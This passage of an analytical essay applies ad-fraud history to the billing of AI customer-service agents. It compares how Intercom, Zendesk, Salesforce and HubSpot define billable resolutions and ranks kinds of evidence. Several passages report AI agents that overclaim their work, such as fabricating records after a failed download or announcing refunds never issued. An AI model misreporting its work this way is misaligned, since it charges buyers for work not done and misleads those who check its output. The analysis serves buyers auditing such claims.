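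Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had made a similar argument in 2006, when he called letting click fraud happen a "perfect economic solution". A year earlier, the company's finance chief had called click fraud a potential threat to Google's business model. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, either view can be right, depending on what the advertisers know and how closely matched they are.

Suppose there will be either no fake clicks or 100, with equal probability, and the advertisers cannot tell which. If the slot is worth $300 to the winner, it would rather pay for fakes than lose the slot, so it sets no limit. The other advertiser would stop after 100 clicks if it won, and because it could stop, it can bid 60 cents a click. The winner pays this price for an average of 150 clicks, so the search engine expects $90, $10 more than it would earn without fraud.

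If the slot is worth $80 to both advertisers, both set limits. Losing the auction then matters less, because the loser gets the slot for free whenever fake clicks exhaust the winner's limit. In equilibrium the advertisers bid only 40 cents, and the search engine expects to earn $40, half of what it would earn without fraud. A search engine therefore has a strong reason to fight fraud on generic search terms, where advertisers value the slot about equally, and less reason on brand names, where one advertiser values it far more than the rest.

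Wilbur and Zhu's model has only one search engine and one slot, and its advertisers cannot move their budgets elsewhere. Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different model, in which a search engine that undercounts invalid clicks hurts itself and better filtering benefits everyone except the fraudsters. Neither result comes from data on what search engines did. Wilbur and Zhu's case for a neutral auditor still holds, because an advertiser cannot tell which model describes its own search engine.

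Buyers of agent work can use the same reasoning. A buyer that knows 20% of the resolutions on its bill are false can work out that each genuine one costs $1.24 and decide whether that is still worth paying. The buyer is harmed when it doesn't know the percentage. The vendor has the least reason to correct its count for customers who save so much by using the agent that they would pay anyway. Prices may also adjust more slowly than in an ad auction, since a buyer under contract may have to wait until renewal to negotiate a lower one.

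### Why estimates of ad fraud differ so much

Most estimates of the scale of ad fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. Methbot is a rare case in which one of these estimates can be compared with the fraudsters' own financial records. White Ops estimated that the scheme could produce 300 million video views a day and assumed a price of $13 per thousand views. Krebs on Security (2016) reported the resulting estimate as $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day, and eWeek's *Methbot Ad Fraud Attack Stealing Millions of Dollars Every Day* reported it as $3 million to $5 million.

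Three hundred million views at $13 per thousand would bring in $3.9 million, about 70 times the $56,000 that the group recorded on that October day. The estimate has almost 19 times as many views and almost four times the price. Some of the price difference is legitimate, since White Ops used what advertisers pay and the group received what was left after intermediaries took their fees. The difference in volume is harder to explain, because even Zhukov's sales pitch offered no more than 50 million views a day. The group put ad space up for sale 442 million times on the recorded day, but fewer than 4% of those offers led to a fake view, so an estimate based on offers or capacity would be far too high.

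The court figure has the opposite bias, because prosecutors count only the losses they can prove. The scheme lasted 27 months, but $7 million is only 125 days' revenue at the October rate. Revenue may have been much lower early on, or some victims may be missing from the total. Still, at White Ops's lower estimate, the scheme would have made $7 million in less than three days.

Other figures measure different things. The Click Fraud Network, which described itself as a community of advertisers, agencies and search providers, estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines and 28.1% of those on other websites may have been fraudulent in the third quarter of 2007. PPC Land reported a 2025 estimate by DoubleVerify, which sells ad verification, that campaigns without its protection waste $336,000 per billion impressions. This is 11% of spending at the price DoubleVerify assumed, $3 per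 thousand impressions. But it includes ads that nobody could see and ads next to unsuitable content, so it is not a fraud rate. DoubleVerify also found that the rate of bot fraud in North America had doubled in a year, but it is hard to judge the cost from that without knowing the starting rate.

Wilbur and Zhu point out a deeper problem with measuring fraud from traffic data. If a researcher can recognise a fake click, the advertiser could have recognised it too and claimed a refund. The fakes that cost advertisers the most go unrecognised, so they are missing from every count. The first market-wide estimates of false claims by AI agents will probably come from companies that sell agent monitoring. A buyer should ask whether these estimates count attempts, errors or money actually paid.

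### How agents change the numbers

Language models lower the cost of faking convincing evidence. Methbot's programmers worked for about a year on fake mouse movements, whereas the agents that Guo and colleagues tested made up whole medical records on the spot when a download failed. The saving hardly matters for a 99-cent claim, because c was already close to zero, but it matters more for expensive work. Suppose a buyer pays $500 for a research report that would take a person $200 worth of effort to fake. Without a penalty, q must be at least 60% to make an extra false claim unprofitable. If a model can fake the report for $1, that minimum rises to almost 100%. With a tenfold penalty, the same drop in cost raises the minimum from 5.5% to 9%.

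Evidence that is easy to fake probably does more harm by lowering q, since a reviewer who looks only for plausible paperwork will find it. The advertising industry reports something similar. The OECD's *AI-Driven CTV Ad Fraud Surges 140% Globally, Causing Financial Harm to Advertisers*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, summarises DoubleVerify's finding that fraud schemes in internet-connected television rose by 140% between early 2025 and early 2026, and attributes the rise to AI. The figure counts schemes, not losses, and comes from a company that sells protection against ad fraud.

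Cheaper models also reduce the cost of honest work, which helps the buyer. If there is no penalty and a genuine resolution costs 10 cents instead of 50, the minimum q needed to deter a vendor from faking the work instead of doing it falls from 49% to 9%. The minimum q needed to deter an extra false claim stays at 99%.

Losing repeat business can account for much of F, even without a penalty clause. Suppose a vendor earns 49 cents on each of 10,000 genuine resolutions a month and expects to keep the customer for another year, which is worth $58,800. Over the past year it has also billed for 100 false claims a month, and it plans to continue. If discovery means refunding those claims and losing the customer, a 2% chance of discovery is enough to make the fraud unprofitable. At 1,000 false claims a month, the chance has to be 17%, because the genuine business the vendor would lose is still worth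 only $58,800. Larger frauds should be easier to notice, though, and the vendor loses more if other customers hear about the fraud.

A named vendor is also easier to hold accountable than Zhukov, who moved money through accounts in six countries. But the threat of losing business or assets weakens when a contract is about to end or the vendor is running out of money. The buyer then depends on whatever penalty and refund terms it has in writing.

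All of this assumes somebody who weighs the odds. An agent that overclaims because of its training does not, and a fine will not change the next report it writes. Its vendor does weigh the odds, but faces a different calculation from a vendor that fabricates claims. Suppose the vendor learns that its agent overclaims and could repair it at a cost of g for each false claim prevented. If it does nothing, it can expect v − q(v + F) from each false claim. Repair is worthwhile only if

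q ≥ (v + g)/(v + F)

At g = $0.10 and with no penalty, the minimum is 110%, so a vendor that only has to give refunds has no financial reason to repair its agent, however thoroughly the buyer checks. A tenfold penalty lowers the minimum to 10%, slightly more than it takes to deter deliberate fabrication. This works only if the penalty also applies to honest mistakes. If it applied only to deliberate fraud, the vendor would do best never to compare its agent's reports with the logs.

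## Choosing the event that triggers payment

Audits and penalties only work against claims that break the contract's definition of the billable event, so a buyer has to get the definition right first.

### Orders that never shipped

The brothers Andrew and Allen Chiu collected commission on cancelled Nordstrom orders without needing to falsify any records. Nordstrom had barred them from its website in 2008 for claiming too many refunds on goods that they said had never arrived. They belonged to FatWallet, a rebate site that shared its commission with them. In January 2010 they discovered that Nordstrom would block their orders and charge them nothing, but would still pay FatWallet a commission. By October 2011 they had placed orders worth about $23.7 million.

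The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brothers Who Defrauded Nordstrom with On-Line Reward Scheme Sentenced* (2012) reports lower proceeds than Edelman and Brandi do, with $1.4 million in commission, of which a little over $650,000 reached the brothers. Every order existed in Nordstrom's system, so an auditor who compared the commission with orders placed would have found no error, but comparing it with orders shipped would have exposed the scheme.

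The brothers went to prison because they meant to deceive Nordstrom, and they kept creating new user names to avoid suspicion. An honest partner whose customers often cancelled would also have earned commission on the cancelled orders.

The Department of Justice blames a programming error, so Nordstrom probably never intended to pay for cancelled orders, but its payments followed the definition in its software. A buyer of agent work should therefore read the contract and also test the billing system by running a few cases that should be free and checking whether they appear on the invoice.

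Paid sales leads have a similar weakness. A lead is the contact details of someone who may want to buy, and some websites earn a fee for each one they collect through a form. Libai, Biyalogorsky and Gerstner, cited by Edelman and Brandi, warned that a website could fill in the forms with names from a phone book. The advertiser can prevent this by paying only for leads that become customers, but a dishonest website may then claim credit for people who would have bought anyway.

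AI agents now sell leads too. Intercom charges $9.99 when its agent Fin finds that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria and routes them onwards, for instance to book a sales call, and $0.99 when Fin finds that they do not. The buyer pays the higher charge whether or not the prospect attends the call. Someone who invents a job title could meet the criteria, and Intercom would be right to bill for them. Intercom also earns about ten times as much when Fin accepts a doubtful prospect as when it rejects one, so the buyer should write criteria that leave little room for judgement.

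### How four vendors define success

Intercom charges for its AI agent, Fin, at most once per conversation. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes two kinds of resolution, both priced at $0.99. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. A customer who leaves in frustration also counts, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. When Fin runs on another company's support software, 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution. Intercom does not charge if the customer goes silent after a clarifying question, because Fin has not yet given an answer.

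Intercom also charges $0.99 for some conversations that end with a human, and the charge can depend on where the buyer wrote the instruction to hand over. The handoff is billable if the instruction is part of a Procedure, a set of steps the buyer configured for a particular kind of request, but free if it is a rule for the buyer's whole workspace. A buyer that wants a human to approve large refunds might be able to write the instruction in either place, and should know that handoffs from a Procedure cost money.

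Some of Intercom's rules are hard to reconcile. Sher promises no charge if a customer asks for a human at any point. But Sher also writes that if the buyer has set Fin to collect information first, and the customer asks for a human and then stops responding, the conversation still counts as resolved and the buyer pays.

Zendesk waits longer and adds a check. Under rules introduced in May 2026, the customer has 72 hours to challenge a conversation. If the customer does not follow up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether it met the request. A conversation that passes is a "verified resolution", and only these count against the buyer's allowance. One that fails is a "contained resolution" and is free, as is any conversation that a human had to finish. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) gives the price as $1.50 per resolution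 bought in advance and $2 otherwise.

Zendesk describes every resolution it charges for as verified. However, the model evaluates the text of the conversation, so it may not catch an agent that overclaims by announcing a refund it never issued. If the agent promises the refund and the customer says nothing more, the transcript looks like a success. Three days may also be too short for the customer to notice that the money has not arrived.

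In November 2026 Zendesk announced a plan called Zendesk Unlimited, now in early access. Buyers budget for outcomes instead of paying a fee for each employee who uses the software. Tutova reports prices from $0.99 for a "conversational outcome" and $0.15 for an "operational" one, such as a back-office task that AI completes. A conversational outcome is an eligible issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both". The buyer and Zendesk no longer have to agree on who resolved an issue, but the buyer also pays for issues its own staff resolve. An employee who resolves 500 eligible issues a month adds at least $495 to the bill. Zendesk itself evaluates whether each outcome is complete.

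Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* lists three conditions for billing. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative, and the session must end without a handoff to a human unless that feedback is explicitly positive. If the customer gives no feedback and does not ask for a human, Salesforce bills after two hours for written messages and ten minutes for voice.

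Salesforce promises buyers that there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under its formal rule the buyer is charged unless the customer says they are unhappy before leaving. Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Prasad Raje, who runs the product at Salesforce, replied that the company cannot see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next. In CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, the consultant Bill Staikos welcomes the move away from charging per user but asks who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up or reopens the issue.

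HubSpot's definition depends more on what its agent did. Resolve247's *HubSpot Breeze Pricing Change* (2026) describes two tests, either of which is enough. One requires that the agent shared a content source, such as a help article, or took an action, and did not hand the conversation to a human. OnTheFuze, an agency that advises HubSpot users, calls the definition strict and thinks it protects the buyer's budget. The definition excludes empty conversations, but an agent can meet it by sharing an article that does not answer the question. Resolve247, which sells a rival product, warns that the definition can cost buyers money. A buyer should ask HubSpot in writing how long it waits before billing and what happens if the customer comes back.

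The other three vendors' rules compare as follows.

| Vendor | Who or what decides | Wait before billing | Meaning of silence | How to challenge a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Fin, from the customer's replies | 24 hours on other companies' support software | Resolved, if Fin's last message was an answer | Look up the charged conversations; the charge goes if the customer returns to the same one |
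| Zendesk (May 2026 rules) | A language model that Zendesk uses | 72 hours | Resolved, if the model agrees | Look up each counted ticket and the reason for its classification |
| Salesforce Help Agent | Fixed rules about feedback and handoffs | 2 hours for messages, 10 minutes for voice | Resolved, after at least two turns | Ask for a report and transcripts |

Salesforce offers the report and transcripts so that a buyer can check whether it applied the rules correctly. A buyer who complains that a silent customer got no help would lose the dispute, because under the rules that silence counts as success.

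Zendesk's records are more detailed. Since May 2026, Zendesk has listed which tickets it counted, when it counted them, and what type of automation resolved each one. It also shows the reason for each classification, although its spending dashboard gives totals instead of a cost per ticket. With these records, buyers can fairly easily spot a charge that looks wrong, but they still need a contract that cancels the charge if they show that the customer got no help.

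Definitions can also change while a buyer is using the product. In April 2025, Zendesk began to count certain automatic replies to tickets from two channels that it had excluded before (Zendesk, 2025). It said it wanted to apply its definition equally to all tickets, which is reasonable, but the change could immediately make the same work more expensive. Ownership changes may bring more revisions. Mitchell (2026), in *Salesforce Debuts Help Agent & Outcome-Based Pricing*, reported that Salesforce had acquired Intercom, by then renamed Fin AI, a week before launching its own charge per resolution. The two products have different rules about silence. A buyer should attach the current definition to the contract, since the vendor can change its help page at any time.

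### Paying for activity or for results

Paying for results can be much more expensive than paying for activity. Salesforce's price list gives the example of a customer who asks where an order is. The agent identifies the customer and looks up the order, and these two actions cost $0.10 each, or $0.20 in total. The same request costs $2 if the buyer pays per conversation, and also $2 if the buyer pays per resolution and the agent succeeds.

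Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 such requests and the agent resolves 700. The buyer pays $200 by action, $2,000 by conversation or $1,400 by resolution. Paying by action works out at 29 cents for each resolved request, and it stays cheaper than paying by resolution unless the agent fails more than nine times out of ten. (The action price leaves out some other charges, such as those for data queries, which the resolution price includes.)

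The comparison changes for longer jobs. If each request takes 15 actions and the agent still resolves 70% of requests, paying by action costs $2.14 per resolution. Salesforce introduced the price per action partly because the flat $2 price was the same for simple and complex work. Paying by action suits short tasks whose steps the buyer can predict. On long tasks the agent may take unnecessary steps, and the buyer pays for every step unless the contract sets a maximum.

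HubSpot's pricing change helped its buyers. According to Macha, HubSpot charged $1 per conversation before April 14, 2026, whether or not the agent resolved it. It now charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. HubSpot reports that its agent resolves 65% of conversations. If it bills by the same definition of "resolved", the bill for 1,000 conversations fell from $1,000 to $325. A buyer could pay for quite a few doubtful resolutions and still be better off.

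### What silence should cost

Suppose a vendor bills for 1,000 resolutions at $0.99 each. Customers confirmed that the answer helped in 400 cases, and the vendor assumed it helped in the other 600 because the customer said nothing more. If a quarter of the assumed resolutions were failures, the buyer paid $990 for 850 real resolutions, or about $1.16 each. If half were failures, each real resolution cost about $1.41.

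The figure of 600 is plausible. In Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), a customer complained that in about 60% of its "automated resolutions" the person had left the conversation, and argued that nothing should count as resolved without confirmation. This was one company's count, made before the new prices took effect, and it does not measure how many of those people still needed help. The failure rate of a quarter is an assumption, but buyers can estimate their own rate by contacting a random sample of silent customers.

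More generally, if *p* is the price, *a* is the share of billed resolutions that are assumed and *u* is the share of those that are unresolved, each real resolution costs

*p*/(1 − *au*)

This lets a buyer compare a loose definition at a low price with a strict one at a higher price. If 60% of resolutions are assumed, a loose contract at $0.99 per resolution costs less per genuine resolution than a strict one at $1.50, unless more than 57% of the assumed resolutions are failures. Failed conversations harm the buyer's customers under either contract, and the definition affects only whether the buyer also pays the vendor for them.

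Vendors have good reasons to resist being paid only for resolutions that customers confirm. Customers often leave without confirming once they have what they need. In the example above, the vendor would go unpaid for 450 of its 850 real resolutions. The vendor would have to charge $2.48 for each confirmed resolution to earn the same $990, so the buyer would save nothing. The vendor would also have a strong incentive to pester customers to confirm.

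Strict definitions also leave some work unpaid. Salesforce does not bill for a conversation that goes to a human without positive feedback, even if, as Martin reports, its agent has already performed "many valuable activities". The vendor still pays for the computing. Peter Chittum of Salesforce Ben points out that charging per resolution is viable only if computing is cheap enough and the agent succeeds often enough. Intercom's charge for handoffs can be seen as payment for such work, since an agent that has checked a customer's identity and gathered the documents has saved somebody time.

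Some rules that look unfair protect the vendor from its buyers. Sher explains that Intercom still charges for a conversation if the buyer's staff take it over or close it after Fin has answered, provided that Fin has not escalated it and the customer has not asked for more help. Without that rule, a buyer could avoid every charge by having staff close each conversation just before it counted as resolved.

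A lower price for assumed resolutions is a reasonable compromise. In the example, the buyer could pay $0.99 for a confirmed resolution and $0.74 for an assumed one, which brings the cost of each real resolution back to $0.99. The two sides could adjust the discount when a new sample shows a different failure rate. The vendor then earns more by helping more of the silent customers, and it does not need every satisfied customer to confirm.

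Another option is to require more than the customer's silence before paying. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handoff to a human, and a language model's judgment that the conversation was resolved. Contracts should also not count silence as a resolution when the customer never asked for anything. Zendesk gives the example of a retailer's agent that offers help with sizes and gets no reply. Intercom does not bill for such unanswered messages.

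### Waiting periods and customers who come back

A waiting period should be long enough for the customer to discover that the work failed. Someone who receives a wrong password link finds out within minutes, so two hours of silence may be good evidence that the agent sent the right one. If a refund normally takes five days to reach a bank account, even 72 hours of silence is weak evidence that the agent issued it. A buyer with several kinds of requests can set a different period for each.

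A longer waiting period does not help if the contract can count a ticket as resolved while the customer is still waiting for staff to reply. Under Zendesk's rules before May 2026, certain automatic replies counted as resolutions if neither the customer nor staff had publicly replied within 72 hours. A support team that took four days to reach a ticket could therefore pay for a resolution because it was slow. The waiting period should start only once the customer has received an answer, and it should not run while the customer is waiting for a human.

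Vendors want to bill promptly, and a contract can allow this if it requires them to reverse the charge when the customer returns. Fin reverses such charges even in a later billing period. Reversals could protect a buyer better than a 72-hour wait after which the charge is final, because some problems take weeks to appear.

However, Intercom's promise applies when the customer returns to the same conversation. A customer who opens a new chat or phones instead may not trigger the reversal. If Fin answers the new chat and the customer leaves again, the buyer could pay $1.98 for one unsolved problem. An agent that solved it the first time would have earned $0.99. Intercom's limit of one charge per conversation does not prevent this, nor would any other limit that counts conversations instead of problems.

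The contract can define an issue as everything that one customer raises about the same order or account within, say, 30 days, and allow one charge per issue. The buyer needs a way to link the conversations, such as an order number. Some customers will have two separate problems with one order, and the vendor could bill for the second if it can show that it was different.

Conversations that run past the end of a month also need a rule. The terms for Fin on other companies' support software allow at most one charge per conversation in one passage, and one per conversation during a billing period in another. Under the second wording, a conversation that starts in May and ends in June might cost twice as much as one that finishes in May.

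### Retries and duplicates

Repeated steps matter most when the buyer pays for activity. In one of Salesforce's examples, an agent helps a technician schedule an appointment. The agent looks up the available time slots twice and Salesforce charges for both lookups, so the appointment takes five billable actions instead of four. If ten technicians each schedule three appointments a day for 20 days a month, the second lookup accounts for $60 of the buyer's $300 monthly bill.

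The second lookup may be useful, for example if none of the first slots suited the customer. But an agent might also repeat a step because the first attempt timed out or because it failed to keep track of completed steps. A contract can exclude from payment any action that returns an error or repeats an earlier request with the same details. It should also cover cases where the first attempt worked but the agent did not detect that. If the agent issues the same refund twice, the buyer needs to recover the extra refund as well as have the bill corrected.

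Buyers should check the arithmetic even in the vendor's published examples. The same price list puts a phone call with four actions at $0.15, which is the price of a single voice action, but its monthly total of $180 for 300 calls implies $0.60 per call.

### Units the buyer can count

A buyer can check a bill most easily if it can count the billable events in its own records. Language models are usually billed by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A buyer can't verify the number of tokens from the text it receives, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, a model might produce the word "overcharging" as two tokens while the company that runs it reports four. The buyer receives the same word but pays for twice as many tokens.

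*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging per token gives the provider an incentive to report splitting the text into more tokens than the model actually produced. The paper also covers the case where the provider has to disclose the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token, so that a customer could reject an implausible split. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is then so hard that no practical method can be expected to do it for long texts.

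But a dishonest provider does not need the longest split. The researchers built a fast method that finds a plausible split at least as long as the true one, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running it. In many of their tests, the gain was significant. They showed that a provider could overcharge this way, but not that any provider does.

Paying per character would remove this opportunity, because a text has the same number of characters however it is split, and the buyer can count them. It would help less with an agent, which generates a lot of text as it plans and calls other software. The buyer may never see that text and would still depend on the vendor's count.

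Buyers of agent work are usually better off paying for an event recorded in a system they control. A retailer can pay for each refund that its payment provider has completed and that matches a valid request, rather than for each refund conversation. A sales team can pay for calls in its own calendar that prospects attended, and a software company can pay for code changes that its staff have accepted. These events take longer and depend partly on the buyer's staff, so a vendor will reasonably want a higher price or a deadline for the buyer to respond. Without a deadline, a buyer could avoid paying for a finished code change by never reviewing it.

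## Collecting evidence the vendor does not control

Many billable events are not recorded in the buyer's systems, so the buyer has to find a record made by someone with no financial interest in the bill. Uber looked for such records when it began to doubt the results of its mobile advertising.

### What Uber alleged and how the cases ended

Uber hired Fetch, a London agency, to place ads to get people to install its app. Fetch hired ad networks, which bought space in apps and on websites, partly through exchanges (marketplaces for ad space). The networks earned money when people installed the app. TUNE, a measurement firm, recorded clicks and credited each install to whoever supplied the last click before it. Under this rule, a network can profit from click flooding, which means reporting huge numbers of clicks on people's phones in the hope that some of those people will soon install the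 app anyway.

Uber sued the ad agency Fetch in September 2017. According to Reuters' *Uber is sued over payment for mobile ads it called fraudulent* (2018), Uber said it had paid Fetch more than $82.5 million and that Fetch's failure to stop fraud had contributed to at least $50 million in damages. Uber dropped the federal case in December to pursue related claims in state court, and in January 2018 Fetch sued Uber for more than $19.7 million in unpaid invoices. Fetch said it had helped Uber watch for fraud, although its contract did not require this, and that its work had helped register more than 35 million riders. Lovely Mobile News' *Fetch countersues Uber after being accused of click fraud in mobile ads* quotes court papers in which Fetch denied having "a duty to personally police all ad fraud" by its suppliers. The companies later settled with a court's approval.

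In June 2019 Uber sued five of the networks, which it said had received $70 million through Fetch between 2015 and 2017. AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* describes the evidence in the complaint. BidMotion and Hydrane had reported buying most of their ads from exchanges such as MoPub. Uber asked MoPub, which said it was "unaware of any such purchases". In reports on YouAppi's ads, a flashlight app had 55,430 daily clicks but only 54,735 daily users. Most of the in-app clicks that YouAppi, Taptica and AdAction reported lacked device identifiers, which would have tied them to particular phones.

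All of this is allegation, and YouAppi (2020) disputed much of it in a court brief. It argued that TUNE had counted the clicks, Fetch had compiled the reports and a third party had supplied the number of users, so YouAppi had written none of the figures that Uber called false. It added that Uber had allowed tracking without device identifiers, which mobile websites cannot provide. The judge had already found an earlier version of the complaint inadequate, partly because it did not explain how YouAppi would have known that the click counts were wrong, or how extra clicks had harmed Uber, which paid only for installs. That ruling did not decide whether the clicks were real. In December 2020, Taptica's parent company agreed to pay $1.7 million to settle. Bhunjun (2020), in *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit*, notes that no court had found wrongdoing.

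The best evidence of harm came when Uber suspended the campaign in March 2017. According to its complaint, total installs hardly fell, because installs without a paid click rose by almost exactly as much as paid installs dropped. In *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, Birmingham quotes Kevin Frisch, who ran this part of Uber's marketing, as saying that the company turned off $100 million of its $150 million annual spending and saw basically no change in installs. If that is right, the networks had been collecting fees for customers who were coming anyway, as eBay's affiliates did. The pause was not a randomised experiment, so a rise in demand that month could have hidden a real loss. It also cannot separate fake clicks from genuine ads that persuaded nobody, though in both cases Uber had paid for installs it would have got for free.

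A sixth network, Phunware, sued Uber in September 2017 for about $3 million in unpaid invoices, and Uber responded with claims of its own. By 2019 Uber was accusing Phunware of a fraud that had cost it $17 million. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber’s Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that Phunware wrote scripts that picked an app's name at random from a list and reported it as the place where an ad had run. Uber also alleged that clicks Phunware attributed to the game Temple Run 2 came from a pornographic search engine that redirected its visitors to the app store. Uber said two Phunware employees had investigated and concluded that click flooding produced most of the installs credited to their company.

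Uber won without a trial on these allegations. On August 12, 2020, the court struck out both Phunware's complaint and its defence as a sanction. Reed Smith, the law firm that represented Uber, says Phunware had destroyed evidence, including the logs that showed exactly where Uber's ads had run. Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020) followed in October and gave Uber $6 million, a quarter of it from an insurer. Every party denied wrongdoing. In its *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, Phunware said it would try to recover its $4.5 million share, plus more than $2 million in costs, through new legal action.

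Uber thus recovered about a third of the losses it attributed to Phunware, and the agreement came more than three years after the campaign stopped. If Phunware had sent Uber the raw placement logs every day, it could not have destroyed them later.

### Who keeps a record and who fills it

Uber's most useful comparisons relied on parties that gained nothing from a false report. MoPub made money by selling ad space, so it had no obvious reason to deny a real sale. Uber could count new riders itself, without help from the networks.

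TUNE measured the campaign on Uber's behalf, but some of the data it stored came from the networks. Uber alleged that Phunware had fed the names of dozens of apps into TUNE's system to hide the sites where ads had really run. If so, TUNE accurately recorded false information. A buyer should therefore ask who supplies the data in a record as well as who keeps it, because an outside firm's dashboard adds little if it only displays what the vendor sends.

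Missing or odd records also need careful interpretation. MoPub's answer is strong evidence if the networks would have bought under their own names, but MoPub might have missed purchases made through another company's account. A count of 55,430 clicks from 54,735 users is possible, since one person can click twice, but it would require users to average more than one click on an Uber ad per day. That is far-fetched enough to justify asking for the raw data.

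### Fake installs and signed messages

App developers usually count installs with a software development kit (SDK), which is code from a measurement firm that they build into the app. When someone first opens the app, this code sends a message to the firm's server. In SDK spoofing, fraudsters send that message even though nobody has installed the app.

Naumann (2018), a fraud specialist at the measurement firm Adjust, described in *Spoofing is for real* how install spoofing developed. Early fakes came from data centres and often contained nonsense, so they were fairly easy to block. From mid-2017, fraudsters collected real device data through their own apps, some of which were useful to the people who installed them. They broke the encryption on the install messages to learn the format, then repeatedly sent a fake click and a fake install until the measurement system's near-immediate confirmation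 showed that one had counted. They also began to route the fakes through apps on strangers' phones, so the connection was real too. Adjust said that up to 80% of the installs in a campaign could be fakes of this kind. That figure is a maximum from a company that sells the remedy, so it does not show how common the problem was.

MarTech's *Adjust launches solution to battle new evolution of ‘SDK spoofing’ for app installs* explains the remedy. The code in the app uses a secret to calculate a signature, a string of characters that works only once. A fraudster who copies an old message cannot calculate a new signature without the secret. Ordinary encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but, as Adjust's *SDK signature* points out, it does not stop anyone from sending a false one.

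A valid signature is good evidence that the message came from a genuine copy of the app. But Adjust warns that its product "isn't an anti-cheating engine" and cannot stop users from exploiting a bug in the app. A signature also doesn't show why somebody installed the app. Adjust's *What is SDK spoofing?* distinguishes spoofing, in which fraudsters fake an install, from click flooding, in which they claim credit for a real one. Signed installs would therefore not have prevented the click flooding that Uber alleged.

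The developer also has to switch the protection on. Until then, Adjust accepts unsigned messages so that people who downloaded an older version of the app still count. With its default settings, Adjust recommends waiting about 14 days after a new version comes out before enforcing signatures.

On iPhones, after someone installs and opens an advertised app, the phone sends a record of the install to the ad network, and the developer can ask for a copy if that network is credited with the install. Apple's *Verifying an install-validation postback* explains that Apple signs these records and publishes a key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Only Apple has the private key that makes the signatures, so a network can pass a record on but cannot forge one. A shared secret gives outsiders weaker proof, because anyone who can use it to check a signature can usually use it to make one too.

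Apple's signature does not cover the record's conversion value, a field that developers use to describe what the user did after installing the app. A network could change that value before showing the record to an advertiser, and the signature would still be valid. The same record may arrive more than once, because a phone that gets no confirmation will try again up to nine times. Apple tells recipients to discard any record whose transaction number they have already seen.

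### Public lists of authorised sellers

Sellers can also counterfeit ad space. In 2017 the Financial Times found 300 accounts selling space falsely labelled as the newspaper's, according to Digiday's *The FT warns advertisers after discovering high levels of domain spoofing*. The FT valued the fake space at £1 million a month. As much fake video space appeared in one day as the newspaper supplied in a month.

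Publishers knew who was allowed to sell ad space on their websites, but buyers had no standard way to look this up. In May 2017, IAB Tech Lab (2017), the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, announced ads.txt, a file that publishers post on their websites. Each line names an exchange, gives the publisher's account number there, and states whether the exchange sells the space directly or as a reseller. A bidder can check an offer against the file and refuse it if the seller is not listed. Exchanges publish a companion file, sellers.json, which lists the accounts they pay.

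That October, the Financial Times checked for itself whether exchanges were still selling counterfeit FT.com ad space. It spent $500 on space labelled as FT.com and found that 24 of 25 exchanges had stopped, as Digiday's *The Financial Times got 24 ad exchanges to stop spoofing its site* reports. The newspaper had already complained about these exchanges, so the change cannot be attributed to ads.txt alone.

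The lists prove that an account has permission to sell a website's space, but not that the ad will appear there. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) gives the example of a respectable sports site that lends its account number to a low-quality imitation for a share of the revenue. The imitation lists the number in its own ads.txt file, and its offers pass all the basic checks. A bidder could refuse every account that several sites share, but that would also exclude legitimate sites with the same owner. The researchers found nearly 80,000 cases of shared accounts, many of them presumably harmless, and confirmed that misinformation sites were using 297 shared accounts across 38 exchanges.

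Exchanges and ad networks earn a share of each sale, so they have little financial reason to look for such arrangements. But many will act when shown the evidence. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, notified 644 ad networks of suspicious sharing, and 81.6% of them fixed problems in their own networks.

Buyers of agent work can make the same mistake with logins. If a vendor's agents and subcontractors all use one account in the buyer's systems, the buyer can tell from its log that a refund came from an approved account, but not which agent issued it. Giving each agent its own login avoids this.

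### Ranking evidence for agent work

The table starts with the evidence that the vendor controls most and ends with the evidence it controls least.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | The agent | What the vendor is claiming | The agent can state anything |
| The vendor's log | The vendor | Which steps the agent took | The vendor can edit, withhold or delete it |
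| A log from systems the buyer runs | The buyer | Which requests the agent made there, and when | A request may fail later or be the wrong one |
| A counterparty's record | An outside company, such as a payment provider or courier | What that company did | It covers only that company's part of the job |
| The final state, read directly | Whoever runs the system; the buyer reads it with its own login | What is true now | It may not show who made the change, or why |
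| The customer's own word | The customer | Whether the problem is solved | Many customers never reply, and some are wrong |

Evidence near the bottom is harder for a vendor to fake, but it may not show what the buyer needs to know. A customer can confirm that a refund arrived without knowing whether the agent or a member of staff issued it. Customers may also lie, for instance to get a second refund.

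The value of the final state as evidence depends on who can change it. If the agent can set a ticket's status to "refunded", that status is just another claim by the agent, like the fake documents that the agents tested by Guo and colleagues saved after a failed download. The payment provider's list of completed refunds is better evidence because the agent cannot edit it and can add to it only by issuing a refund.

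Vendor logs are still useful for catching agents that overclaim, because a vendor that doesn't know about the overclaiming has no reason to falsify its logs.

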